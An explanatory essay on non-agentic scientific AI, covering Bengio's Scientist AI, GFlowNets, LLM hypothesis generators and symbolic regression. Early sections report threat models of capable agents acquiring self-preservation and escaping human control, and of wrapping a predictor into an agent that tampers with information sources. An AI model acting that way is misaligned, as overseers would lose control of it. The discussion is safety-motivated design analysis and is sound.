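# Experiment Selection and Hypothesis Generation by Non-Agentic Scientific AI

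## What a goal-free scientific predictor is, and where experiments enter

A goal-free scientific predictor is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that answers questions about the world with probabilities and does nothing else. For example, it might estimate how likely a compound is to slow the growth of a tumour. It does not run a laboratory, and its designers do not give it a preferred outcome. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed the most prominent design of this kind, Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. The lead author, Yoshua Bengio, is a pioneer of deep learning, and his organisation, LawZero, is now building the system. LawZero (2026) announced in September that Canada and Germany would fund the work with up to 300 million Canadian dollars. LawZero's *Research* page lists scientific breakthroughs and the oversight of more autonomous AI among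 the expected uses.

The proposal is a response to AI agents, which are systems that select their outputs for their effects on the world, in pursuit of a goal. Bengio and colleagues fear that very capable agents would acquire subgoals such as self-preservation, whatever goal they started with, and that people could lose control of them. A predictor would have an agent's knowledge but pursue no goal. But existing data can answer only some scientific questions, and the usual way to get new data is to run an experiment, which is an action that somebody or something has to choose.

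### The research cycle

Bengio and colleagues describe research as a cycle. Scientists form several theories that could explain the observed data. They then design an experiment whose outcome should favour some of the theories over others, run it, and add the new observations to the data.

In *The Use of AI-Robotic Systems for Scientific Discovery* (Gower, Korovin and colleagues, 2024), a theory explains and predicts phenomena in the real world. A model represents the theory in a local setting and stands in for the thing under study, as a set of equations can stand in for a yeast cell's chemistry. Researchers reason between theories and data by deduction, induction and abduction. Deduction derives consequences from a law, and it is the only one of the three that guarantees its conclusions if the premises are true. Induction goes from observations to a general law. Abduction looks for a particular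 fact that would explain a particular observation: if yeast needs sugar, and a culture is thriving in an unknown liquid, then the liquid probably contains sugar.

Induction can produce a law that fits every observation but is false. In an example from Gower and colleagues, someone sees ten yeast cultures thrive in sugar solution and ten others die in plain water, and concludes that yeast needs sugar to thrive. This law fits all twenty cultures, but it is false because baker's yeast can grow on ethanol.

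Bayesian probability is a way to keep both possibilities open. Each theory has a prior, which is its probability before the data come in, and a likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data if the theory is true. Multiplying the two, then rescaling so that the results for all theories sum to one, gives the posterior, which is each theory's probability given the data.

Bengio and colleagues want a prior that favours short theories and halves with every extra bit needed to write a theory down. In an example with invented numbers, there are two theories of yeast, "sugar only" and "sugar or ethanol". If "sugar or ethanol" is two bits longer, it starts with a probability of 0.2 and "sugar only" with 0.8. Both theories fit the twenty cultures equally well, so those data don't change the probabilities, and neither would another hundred flasks of sugar solution.

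Suppose yeast is put in ethanol, where growth has a probability of 0.05 under "sugar only" (perhaps because the flask is contaminated) and 0.9 under "sugar or ethanol". If the culture grows, the products are 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. After these are rescaled to sum to 1, "sugar only" falls from 0.8 to 0.18 and "sugar or ethanol" rises from 0.2 to 0.82. If the culture dies, "sugar only" rises to 0.97.

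The same calculation can be done in bits. Gower and colleagues describe a rule, minimum message length, under which the best hypothesis minimises the information in the hypothesis plus the information in the data given the hypothesis. After growth in ethanol, the total is about 4.6 bits for "sugar only" and about 2.5 for "sugar or ethanol", so the second hypothesis is better under this rule even though it is longer.

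One flask of ethanol showed something that further analysis of the first twenty cultures could not have. Experiments can provide information that existing data don't contain, so a scientific predictor that only analyzes existing data would be of limited use.

### The design of Scientist AI

Scientist AI has two parts. A world model generates cause-and-effect theories and weights them by their posterior probability. An inference machine takes a question and a candidate answer and returns the answer's probability, averaged over all the theories using those weights. Before the ethanol test, it should give the yeast a 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.22 probability of growing. A network trained in the ordinary way might converge on the "sugar only" theory and return 0.05. Bengio and colleagues consider such overconfidence a safety hazard because the neglected theory may be the one in which an action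 does harm.

Nobody can list every possible theory for an interesting problem, so in practice neural networks would approximate both the posterior and the averaging. The inference machine could learn largely from synthetic examples that the world model generates. Bengio and colleagues compare this with Go, whose rules fit on a page of code, although playing well takes a large network. That network can train on any number of games generated from the rules. The system would then need only enough real data to identify the leading theories. For the laws of physics, they suggest that a relatively small number of experiments could in principle be enough, provided they are well chosen.

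The design keeps goals out mainly by giving the system no reward from the world and no memory between queries. A system trained by reinforcement learning learns by trial and error to collect reward, and it can raise that reward by changing its surroundings. Training Scientist AI would change only the network's internal parameters, to fit a fixed set of data under a fixed prior. Each question goes to a fresh copy, and the same question gets the same answer, so the system has nowhere to store a goal from one query to the next.

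The training data also need care, because people wrote most of them, often for their own purposes. The design therefore treats a written claim as evidence that someone made it, and infers separately whether it is true. *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview from LawZero by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, gives the example of Ptolemy, who wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth. The claim is false, but it is true that Ptolemy wrote it.

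How much of this will work is uncertain. Bengio and colleagues say that researchers have so far tried the relevant inference methods only on theories that fall within a single domain and are short enough for a network much smaller than the leading AI models to generate. They also concede that a search through possible theories can miss a good one without any sign of it. Human science has the same problem. Their partial remedy is to give the system every theory scientists have already proposed, but this helps least in the newest areas of science.

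In LawZero's overview, Fornasiere and colleagues call the question-answering part an estimator and grant that it cannot, alone, do much of what scientific inquiry requires, such as generating hypotheses or asking insightful questions. They assign those tasks to a generator, which they hold to a lower standard of neutrality because the estimator checks its output. In the formal safety argument of *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), any agency the system needs goes into a scaffold, which is explicit code around the predictor that determines what to ask it and what to do with its answers.

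### What would make it an agent

"Agent" is a slippery word, and Bengio and colleagues break it into three elements, each a matter of degree:

- **Intelligence** is the ability to acquire knowledge and to reason with it.
- **Affordances** are the actions open to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome may be brilliant and still have none.
- **Goal-directedness** is a preference for one outcome over another, all else being equal. A chess program is built to prefer winning.

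On this account, a classifier trained only to give accurate probabilities has no preference, but one whose trainers count a certain class double has a very small one. Bengio and colleagues argue that the dangers they describe require all three elements, so removing any one would prevent most of them. Scientist AI is supposed to have no goal-directedness and very few affordances, since it can only compute probabilities. Restricting one element should be enough, but they restrict two because agency comes in degrees and they want a safety margin.

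Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent. The user would only need a program that repeatedly asks it what an agent would do to reach some goal, carries out the answer, and includes the result in the next question. The research cycle looks uncomfortably similar, since the system suggests an experiment and the result informs its next suggestion. In the version they propose, people perform or simulate the experiments, and the aim is to distinguish between theories. They still see a need to guard against plans that tamper with the sources of information, and would exclude such plans from the experiments under consideration.

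### Can predictions replace an experimenting agent?

Bengio and colleagues claim that probabilistic predictions are enough to design experiments, and that scientific discovery therefore does not need reinforcement-learning agents. The yeast example shows why this is plausible. The two theories gave probabilities of 0.05 and 0.9 for growth in ethanol but identical probabilities for another flask of sugar, so the predictions alone gave reason to choose the ethanol flask. A system that predicts the result of each possible experiment under each theory provides what is needed to rank the experiments without running any. Where there are too many possible experiments to list, a separate network would learn to propose informative ones. Before anyone ran a proposed experiment, a guardrail would estimate its probability of causing harm and block it if that probability exceeded a threshold.

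This is an argument with a training recipe, and it is most convincing when someone has already thought of the theories and the possible experiments, as someone had to do with ethanol.

By contrast, Ross King, who led the building of the early robot scientists Adam and Eve, calls AI Scientists "integrated scientific agents" in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026). They originate hypotheses, design and execute experiments, interpret the results and revise their beliefs. King writes that "a useful predictor is not automatically a scientist" and that any break in this loop "returns the system to the status of a tool".

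This disagreement is partly about words. King uses a standard textbook's definition of AI as the study of agents that act to achieve their goals, which makes an AI Scientist an agent by definition. It doesn't follow that science needs an agent. King also treats "tool" as a demotion, but a tool is what Bengio and colleagues want to build.

People usually define a predictor's problem, fix the form of its inputs and outputs, select its training data and decide what counts as success. King cites AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure program, whose database holds predictions for more than 200 million proteins. AlphaFold is a huge achievement, but programs like it do not decide which questions are worth asking or design the experiments that would settle them. If predictions become plentiful and easy to produce, choosing questions and designing experiments may be what limits the pace of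 research.

The two camps disagree less about reinforcement learning than their vocabulary suggests. King also co-authored the chapter by Gower and colleagues, which describes a robot scientist as having agency to test hypotheses in the real world. But the chapter concludes that active learning, in which a model chooses which data to collect next to improve its predictions, is the best analogy for scientific discovery and a more useful guide for designers than reinforcement learning. So even people who build machines to run experiments do not think the machines have to be reward-seekers of the usual kind.

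King also offers a scale for how much of the work a system does without people:

| Level | What the system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No scientific autonomy | Performs only the calculations or searches requested | Formulate questions, hypotheses, experiments and conclusions |
| 1: Task autonomy | Performs one bounded task, such as analysing data | Define the task, supply inputs, interpret the result |
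| 2: Workflow autonomy | Combines several tasks; may propose hypotheses or experiments | Control the programme; select, approve and pass on information |
| 3: Closed-loop autonomy | Selects and runs experiments and updates a model, within a preset question and range of experiments | Set the objective, the available actions and the limits |
| 4: Research-programme autonomy | Forms its own subsidiary questions and pursues them within a broad domain | Set high-level goals, resources, ethical limits and review points |
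| 5: Open-ended autonomy | Identifies important problems and invents new concepts and methods | Nothing that the discovery process depends on |

Scientist AI, used as its designers describe, would fit best at level 2. It could propose theories and experiments, and people would choose among them, run the experiments and report the results. Self-driving laboratories, which combine automated equipment with an algorithm that uses past results to choose the next experiments, belong at level 3. A higher level does not mean better science. King notes that a level 3 system may make an important discovery while a level 5 system produces trivial or wrong work. King also notes that people may keep a highly capable system under close supervision for safety or legal reasons.

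Giving a whole system a single level hides some of what matters here, though, because different people or systems can do different steps of the cycle. The steps are proposing theories, scoring possible experiments, planning their order, checking them for hazards, approving them and running them. Which of these can be left to a predictor, and which need something that acts?

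## Proposing hypotheses

The research cycle starts with theories, and a predictor can supply them without needing a goal or a preference among them, by drawing at random from its posterior. After the ethanol flask in the yeast example, about 82 of every 100 draws would be "sugar or ethanol" and 18 would be "sugar only". Drawing the less likely theory some of the time is useful because the next experiment may favour it.

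This is trivial with two theories but not with a realistic number, because rescaling needs a total over every theory, and nobody can list them all. Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, avoid this problem by learning to sample in proportion to a score without a list of the alternatives. Emmanuel Bengio, Jain and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio, introduced them in *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation* (2021).

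### How a GFlowNet works

A GFlowNet builds an object one piece at a time. It could build a molecule from fragments, a protein from amino acids or, in principle, a theory from symbols. A separate function then gives the finished object a positive score.

Suppose there are three possible molecules, with scores of 1, 2 and 7. A system that maximises the score returns the third molecule every time. A fully trained GFlowNet returns the first molecule 10 percent of the time, the second 20 percent and the third 70 percent.

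The method works like water running through a system of pipes. The three molecules' scores add up to 10, so 10 units enter at the empty starting point, and each finished molecule drains as many units as its score. At every half-built molecule, the flow in must equal the flow out. Suppose the first fragment is either A or B, where A can become the molecule scored 1 or the one scored 2, and B can only become the one scored 7. Then 3 units must flow through A and 7 through B. The network picks each piece in proportion to the flow, so it picks A 30 percent of the time, and a third of those times it finishes with the molecule scored 1. The probability of building that molecule is therefore 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.1, which matches its share of the total score.

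An untrained network has to guess the flows. Jain, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Biological Sequence Design with GFlowNets*, trained theirs with a penalty called trajectory balance. For sequences built letter by letter, where only one route leads to each object, it is:

penalty = (log(Z × P / R))²

Here Z is the network's estimate of the total score, P is the probability that the network builds this object, and R is the object's score. For the first molecule, the correct values give 10 × 0.1 / 1 = 1, whose logarithm is zero, so there is no penalty. If the network built that molecule 20 percent of the time, the ratio would be 2 and the penalty about 0.48. At 5 percent, the ratio would be one half and the penalty again about 0.48.

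Training corrects the network for making a good molecule too often as well as too rarely. Ordinary reinforcement learning does not correct for making the best molecule too often, because making it every time maximises expected reward. During training, the network also makes some of its choices at random, which stops it from producing the same few molecules and never trying the rest.

Molecules are harder to sample than sequences because the same molecule can usually be built in several orders. Some earlier methods treated each order as a separate route. If the molecule scored 2 had three routes, such a method would in effect score it 6 and return it 43 percent of the time. Larger molecules have many more routes, so the error can grow exponentially with size. A flow network avoids this by merging routes that lead to the same partial molecule. Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues proved that if training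 satisfies the flow condition everywhere, the network samples molecules exactly in proportion to their scores.

Raising the scores to a higher power brings sampling closer to maximising. Squaring scores of 1, 2 and 7, for example, gives 1, 4 and 49, which increases the third molecule's share of samples from 70 to 91 percent.

The samples come from the posterior if the score is a theory's prior times its likelihood, but they reflect something people want if the score is a molecule's predicted ability to kill bacteria. The method is the same in both cases, and much of it comes from reinforcement learning. Its inventors call the score a "reward" and the sampler a "policy", and Jain and colleagues note that for sequences built letter by letter, the original training rule is equivalent to a reinforcement-learning method called soft Q-learning. A proposer of this kind therefore stays free of goals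 mostly because of the score chosen for it, and because its only "actions" are to add pieces to a draft.

### Results with molecules and proteins

Most of the practical work uses the second kind of score, which measures usefulness. Variety is valuable even there. Jain and colleagues describe a typical search for an antibiotic, in which computers screen about a million candidates, cell experiments test about a thousand, mouse trials about ten, and human trials about one. The early screens are cheap and imperfect. If the top thousand candidates are nearly identical, a flaw missed in the computer screening could make them all fail later tests.

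On a simulated task of designing antimicrobial peptides (short chains of amino acids that kill microbes), a GFlowNet proposed more varied candidates than DynaPPO, a reinforcement-learning method, and they scored almost as well. *Improving Generative Flow Networks with Path Regularization* (2022) compares each method's best 100 candidates. The average score was 0.932 for the GFlowNet and 0.938 for DynaPPO. The average distance between two candidates was 22.3 for the GFlowNet and 12.1 for DynaPPO, and the GFlowNet's candidates were about three times as far from the nearest known peptide as DynaPPO's.

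*Energy-based generative models for monoclonal antibodies* (Pereira, Minoux and colleagues, 2025) reports less favourable results for a GFlowNet. The task was to improve an antibody that binds to a piece of the coronavirus spike protein. The paper compares the GFlowNet with Markov chain Monte Carlo, an older and slower method that moves from one candidate to the next and, given enough time, also samples in proportion to a score. The two did about equally well when the score ignored or penalised uncertainty about how tightly an antibody would bind. When the score rewarded uncertainty, to encourage exploration, the GFlowNet did worse, and doubling its training did not help. The proof that a GFlowNet samples correctly assumes perfect training, so it does not guarantee correct sampling here. If a model that proposes theories fell short in the same way, some theories would appear less often than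 the evidence warrants, and nobody would have the true posterior to compare against.

A molecule with a good score can also be impractical to make. In *SyntheMol-RL*, Swanson, Liu and colleagues (2026) searched for antibiotics against *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of drug-resistant infections. A GFlowNet generated 1,152 molecules that passed their computer filters, from about 10,000 attempts, while the two versions of their reinforcement-learning system generated 186 and 205. But chemical suppliers would make only some of the molecules from the GFlowNet and another unrestricted generator, at up to 62 times the cost of SyntheMol-RL's molecules. The team did not test any of the GFlowNet's molecules.

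SyntheMol-RL combines only building blocks that chemists can buy, using reactions they know to work. Of the 79 molecules that suppliers made from its designs, 13 strongly inhibited the bacteria, and seven of those were structurally new. One, synthecin, stopped the growth of drug-resistant *S. aureus* in infected wounds in mice. This is the best laboratory result in this comparison, and a reinforcement learning method produced it. However, SyntheMol-RL samples its building blocks in proportion to their estimated value, much as a GFlowNet would, and its practical advantage came from designing only molecules that chemists can make.

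GFlowNets can learn a similar restriction. In a 2026 benchmark from *Synthesizable Molecular Generation via Soft-constrained GFlowNets with Rich Chemical Priors*, none of the molecules from an older GFlowNet that assembles fragments counted as synthesizable, compared with 94.5 percent from the new version. The new version's molecules also scored higher but were slightly less varied. These assessments were made by computer, and chemists have yet to confirm them in the lab.

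### Hypotheses in words

A molecule has a standard notation and a score that a computer can calculate, but a hypothesis in words, such as "this disease gets worse because these cells stop clearing debris", has neither. A theory in the form of an equation is in between, and methods for discovering equations have a separate history. Researchers mostly use language models to propose hypotheses in words, and the best-known systems are agents.

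*Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis, Weng et al., 2025) describes Google's Co-Scientist, which starts from a research goal that a scientist types in. Some copies of Google's Gemini model then generate hypotheses from the literature, and others criticise them. A ranking agent runs a tournament that compares pairs of hypotheses in simulated debates, and the winners gain rating points as chess players do. Other agents combine and refine the leading hypotheses for the next round.

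Co-Scientist suggested existing drugs that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and some of them inhibited leukaemia cells in laboratory tests. It also proposed that certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria by taking tails from a range of viruses. A group at Imperial College London had already found this in experiments but had not yet published it. The match is impressive, although part of the answer was in the literature, because the group had earlier published a paper on these pieces of DNA taking virus tails.

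Robin, a system from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, carried out more of the research cycle. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) used it to look for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. Robin proposed helping a layer of cells behind the retina to engulf debris, and it listed drugs that might do so. Human researchers tested the drugs on cultured cells, and Robin analysed the data and suggested what to try next. One of its suggestions, ripasudil, made the cells engulf more. Doctors in Japan already prescribe ripasudil for glaucoma, so its safety in the eye is partly known, but an effect in cultured cells does not show that the drug would preserve patients' sight.

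Both systems are agentic in King's sense, because they break a goal into subtasks, choose tools, inspect intermediate results and change their plans. This sense does not require a system to operate a laboratory. Unlike a posterior sampler, both systems also select hypotheses by how well those hypotheses serve the user's goal. Co-Scientist's tournament is closer to maximisation than to sampling, since it promotes the winning hypotheses.

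It is less clear that agency produced the hypotheses. A scaffold could query a predictor for candidate mechanisms, then for the probability of each, and pass the list to a person. People had already done much of the work in the macular degeneration project. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar et al., 2026) points out that humans specified the problem, provided the dataset and defined success.

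### The hypothesis hivemind

A laboratory might use several models to propose hypotheses in the hope of getting a wider range of ideas. Bisht and colleagues tested this in an experiment they call the "hypothesis hivemind". They used twelve models, three each from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI, with 50 workshop papers on materials science and 52 papers from the journal *PLOS Biology*. In one task, the models read a summary of a paper's experiments and had to recover the hypothesis behind them. This task has a more or less correct answer, so the models ought to agree. In the other task, they read the full paper and proposed a new hypothesis that went beyond it.

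Each model answered ten times for each paper and task, which made 24,480 hypotheses in all. The researchers converted every hypothesis into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how similar the lists were. A value of 1 means that two lists point in the same direction. For the new hypotheses, the averages were:

| Pair of hypotheses | Materials science | Biology |
|---|---|---|
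| Same model, same paper | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Models from different makers, same paper | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Different papers | 0.39 | 0.30 |

Switching to another company's model made little difference. A second measure, the Vendi score, estimates how many distinct ideas a set contains. Ten hypotheses about materials scored 2.9 when they came from one model and 3.6 when they came from ten different models. In biology, the score rose from 2.6 to 3.1.

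Bisht and colleagues think the cause is probably preference training, in which companies adjust a model towards answers that human raters like. Raters tend to like familiar answers, and unlike the GFlowNet's penalty, preference training is not designed to keep each answer at its proper share. But the experiment did not compare models before and after preference training, so it cannot separate this cause from the effect of training all the models on much the same literature. The instructions to start from a gap or open question identified in the paper may also have contributed. Ten human scientists given the same instructions might also have converged, but the study had no human group for comparison.

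Agreement is not a fault in itself, because two systems with the same prior and data would produce the same mix of hypotheses if both sampled correctly from the posterior. The worry is that language models agree more closely than the evidence justifies. Similarity scores alone can't show that, but they do show that asking four companies' models is a poor substitute for getting four independent opinions.

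Adding more agents may not improve hypotheses much. Bisht and colleagues argue that critics and tournaments only reorder ideas that the underlying model has already produced. They cite an analysis of AI scientists in which the choice of model accounted for 41.4 percent of the explained variation in success and the scaffold for 1.5 percent. The same work found that agents ignored evidence in 68 percent of runs and revised a belief after a refutation in only 26 percent.

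Another remedy is to change the training data. Journals rarely publish failed experiments, so a model trained on journal articles has few examples of them. Bisht and colleagues describe a 2016 project that trained a model on unpublished failed attempts to make crystals. The model chose conditions for making new vanadium selenites more successfully than experienced chemists did.

### Judging ideas before and after the work

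A hypothesis that looks promising on paper can still lead to a poor project. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) compared AI-generated and human research ideas after they had been carried out. In an earlier experiment by the same group, experts in language processing had rated AI-generated ideas as more novel than those of human experts. For the new study, 43 researchers each carried out a randomly assigned idea, from either a person or an AI, and typically spent more than 100 hours on it. Reviewers who did not know the source then judged the finished projects. Between idea and finished project, scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ones, enough to close the earlier gap and, on many measures, reverse it.

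The models in that study are now old, and newer ones may propose better projects. But a first impression from a human or simulated panel will probably remain weak evidence that an idea will work, which weakens the case for tournaments that judge ideas on argument alone.

It would be better to have a predictor forecast what the experiment will find. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models and neuroscientists could tell a study's real abstract from a version with altered results. The models picked the real one 81 percent of the time and the experts 63 percent. But choosing between two finished abstracts is easier than forecasting from a plan, because the text around the result may give it away.

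In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) set a task closer to the real one, which was to predict which of two research ideas would score higher on a set of benchmarks. A model they trained for this, with access to a search of earlier papers, was right 77 percent of the time. The general-purpose models they tried did no better than chance. So forecasting results seems to be learnable, but in 2025 general ability was not enough for it. A proposer could use such a forecaster to discard weak ideas without testing them and without any goal beyond accuracy.

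### Can a language model invent new axioms?

All these hypotheses use existing scientific concepts. Tom Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, uses Einstein's general theory of relativity as a case study in *LLMs can't jump* to argue that language models are "structurally incapable" of the leap to new basic assumptions.

The first part of the argument is that induction could not have helped Einstein when he began work on gravity in 1907. Newton's theory fit the data well. Its one known anomaly was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had blamed on an undiscovered planet. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no error to reduce. Deduction could not have helped either, because it needs axioms to start from. Zahavy accepts that a modern language model, given Einstein's assumptions, could plausibly derive the rest of the theory and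 might even catch the mistake that delayed him by two years.

That leaves abduction, the invention of an explanation. Einstein imagined that an observer in free fall would feel no gravity, and that a physicist in an accelerating box would feel something just like gravity. He concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent. Zahavy thinks Einstein got there by simulating a bodily experience, which a system trained on text has no access to. He proposes giving AI systems interactive simulated worlds where they can try out such scenarios.

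The proofs of famous open problems in mathematics that AI produced in 2026 do not refute this. Zahavy had already conceded that AI was rapidly mastering proof, and he tailored his proposal to the physical sciences. A mathematician proving a conjecture also starts with the axioms and the statement to be proved. The proofs do make it harder to dismiss language models as mere pattern-matchers, since a long proof can require inventive intermediate steps.

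The historical case is less general than it looks. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) offers Max Planck as a counterexample. In 1900, he faced measurements of radiation that flatly contradicted classical physics. The error signal was enormous, and small corrections could not remove it, but Planck still had to propose a physical possibility that the old theory did not contain. A shortage of data therefore cannot fully explain why such leaps are hard.

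Zahavy also considers the reply that general relativity is the simpler theory, because it unifies inertia and gravity, so a system searching for short theories would favour it. He answers that this simplicity was visible only afterwards, and that reaching the theory involved abandoned equations and extra complexity. This is a good point about search, but it is not an objection to favouring short theories when scoring them. A predictor that does so might well rank general relativity highly once somebody had written it down. The difficulty is generating it, and a posterior sampler has that difficulty as much as a language model does, since it can only return theories that its generator can build.

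Researchers have begun to test the claim by training models only on text that predates a discovery, then checking whether the models can reach it. Michael Hla, working independently, trained small language models this way. One of them, *GPT-1905*, was trained on about 40 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English books and newspapers published before 1905, the year of Einstein's special theory of relativity. An earlier version used text only up to 1900. When given experimental results from the period, the earlier model at one point inferred that light comes in separate pieces, roughly what Einstein proposed in 1905. It also explained particles in terms of steam engines and rivers. *GPT-1905* has 3.29 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so failures at this scale are weak evidence of what a large model could do.

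Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter version in *The Einstein Test*. An expert committee would choose a historical breakthrough and give the system everything known before it and nothing known after. They admit that preparing such a dataset would be difficult, and a single leaked sentence could spoil the result. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) suggests instead using artificial worlds with hidden laws that appear in no textbook. If AI systems found simple theories in those worlds but made no comparable advances in the real one, one reason might be that physics has few simple, testable revolutions left.

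## Finding equations that people can read

Equations are the easiest theories for a computer to handle, because it can write them down and score them against data. Symbolic regression searches for a short formula that fits a set of measurements. Ordinary regression adjusts only the numbers in a fixed form, such as a straight line, while symbolic regression also searches for the form. It needs no goal in the outside world, because it works on a fixed set of data and changes only formulas.

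Kepler's third law is a convenient example. If a is the radius of a planet's orbit, in units of the Earth's, the planet takes P = a^1.5 years to go round the Sun. But a cubic polynomial can pass exactly through any four points, and this one fits Earth, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn as well as Kepler's law does:

P = −0.2351 + 0.9279a + 0.3163a² − 0.009147a³

| Planet | Orbital radius | Period from Kepler's law (years) | Period from the cubic (years) |
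|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.88 | 1.88 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.87 | 11.87 |
| Saturn | 9.537 | 29.45 | 29.45 |
| Uranus | 19.19 | 84 | 69 |
| Neptune | 30.07 | 165 | 65 |

Kepler's law holds for all six planets. The cubic is badly wrong for the last two, but Kepler could not have rejected it for that reason, because nobody had discovered those planets yet.

Penalizing length rules out the cubic without new data. If every number, variable and operation counts as one symbol, Kepler's law has three symbols (a, the power operation and 1.5) and the cubic has 17. Adding 0.01 to a formula's error for each symbol gives Kepler's law a score of 0.03 and the cubic 0.17, and the formula with the lower score is chosen. The 0.01 is arbitrary, but the size of the penalty matters when data are noisy, because a much smaller one accepts formulas that fit the noise and a much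 larger one excludes real structure.

### How the search works

BACON, one of the first programs for finding readable equations, was developed by Patrick Langley, Herbert Simon and their collaborators in the 1970s and 1980s. It looked for combinations of measurements that stay constant. For example, let P be a planet's orbital period in years and a its average distance from the Sun in astronomical units. From Mars to Jupiter, P/a rises from 1.23 to 2.28, while P/a² falls from 0.81 to 0.44. Multiplying the two gives P²/a³, which is 1 for both planets, as Kepler's third law states. King thinks BACON mattered more for showing that a machine could carry out part of scientific discovery as a series of explicit operations than for the laws it rediscovered.

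BACON worked on idealised data. Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson's 2009 evolutionary program, Eureqa, helped make the method practical for noisy measurements, according to Cranmer's short history in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (2023). Eureqa is closed-source, and scientists now seldom use it. PySR is Cranmer's open-source alternative.

PySR starts with several populations of short random formulas, such as a + 3.2. It draws a few formulas from a population and usually picks the one with the best score. It then copies that formula and changes the copy at random, perhaps by swapping a plus sign for a multiplication sign. The copy replaces the oldest formula rather than the worst, which keeps the search from settling too early on one form. After many changes, PySR simplifies the algebra and tunes the constants with a standard numerical optimiser.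 For example, a random change might produce a², and the tuning would then change the exponent from 2 to 1.5.

The program delays simplifying formulas because small changes can turn some pointless ones into useful ones. For example, x × x − x × x equals zero, but changing one symbol turns it into x × x − x × y. At the end, the program gives the user a list of the best formulas it found, one for each length.

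Cranmer tested PySR on nine formulas that scientists had originally found from data, with five runs of up to an hour for each. PySR found Kepler's law and six others every time, but never found Planck's law of radiation or Rydberg's formula for spectral lines. Two methods based purely on neural networks found none of the nine. A run counted as a success if the right formula appeared anywhere on the list of candidates, so a user who didn't know the answer would still have had to pick it out.

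SINDy, which Steven Brunton, Joshua Proctor and Nathan Kutz published in 2016, avoids the random search. It is mostly for laws of change over time, which it writes as a weighted sum:

dx/dt = c₁f₁(x) + c₂f₂(x) + … + cₙfₙ(x)

The user supplies a library of possible terms, f₁ to fₙ, and SINDy looks for weights, most of them zero, that fit the data. If x is the amount of yeast in a flask, the library might be 1, x, x² and x³. Ordinary regression would give every term some weight. SINDy sets the small weights to zero, refits the rest and repeats until the selection stops changing. The result might be dx/dt = 0.5x − 0.05x², which describes growth that slows as the flask fills up. The method is quick, but it cannot find a term that is missing from the library. If the library held only whole powers of a, it could not return Kepler's a^1.5, and its best fit would look much like the cubic.

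### Description length as a score

The Bayesian approach gets rid of the arbitrary penalty. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2025), in *Bayesian symbolic regression*, score a formula by its description length, the combined information in formula and data, as in the yeast example. They approximate it as:

description length = −log(likelihood) + ½(k + 1) log N − log(prior)

Here k is the number of adjustable constants in the formula, N is the number of measurements, and the likelihood is evaluated at the best-fitting constants. The middle term is there because a formula with many constants may fit well only for a small share of their possible values. The formula with the shortest description also has the highest posterior probability.

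Suppose 100 noisy measurements fit Kepler's law and the cubic equally well. Kepler's law has one adjustable constant and the cubic has four, so the cubic's description is longer by 1.5 × log 100. That makes the cubic 1,000 times less probable, even before the prior penalizes its extra operations. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo base their prior on how often each operation appears in a collection of existing formulas. This choice is still somewhat arbitrary, as they admit, but anyone can inspect and dispute it, and its influence fades as data accumulate.

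The Bayesian machine scientist is a program that draws formulas from the posterior by Markov chain Monte Carlo. It does for formulas what the world model in Scientist AI is supposed to do for theories in general. In a test on a noisy straight line, PySR fitted the noise with overcomplicated formulas when the noise was high. The Bayesian program sometimes chose formulas that were too simple, but this reduced accuracy only slightly because the error they introduced was much smaller than the noise. The program's creators ran this simple test themselves and used PySR's default settings.

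### Discovery or memory?

Language models can replace random changes with educated guesses. In *LLM-SR* (2024), a model writes a formula as a short computer program with blanks for the constants, an optimiser fills in the blanks, and the model then improves on the best attempts. However, the model may have memorised the answer. On a standard set of equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, the method often achieved a close fit in a single pass, which looks more like recall than discovery. PySR's test on famous laws doesn't guard against this either, although a random search has no memorised physics to draw on.

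*LLM-SRBench* (Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tries to make recitation harder. For 111 problems it rearranges textbook equations, much as one might give a planet's period and ask for the radius of its orbit. For another 128 it combines familiar terms with invented ones. The best method found the right form for 31.5 percent of the rearranged equations and for at most 28.1 percent of those with invented terms in any field. The language models tested were small and are now old. But *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026) still reports single-digit percentages on this benchmark for the methods it compares, using instructions meant to stop the AI judge from misreading the equations. *A-SR* (2026) points out that rearranging an equation also leaves recognisable pieces of it in place.

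A more direct way to guard against recall is to test which formulas the models already know. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave fourteen models only the input and output variables of 118 research problems and asked for the published formula. All fourteen models could recall the same 11 formulas, and none could recall any of 46 others. They then altered each law, for example by adding a term for the energy that an earthquake's waves lose as they travel, and built a simulator of the altered version. The models had to find the new law by querying the simulator.

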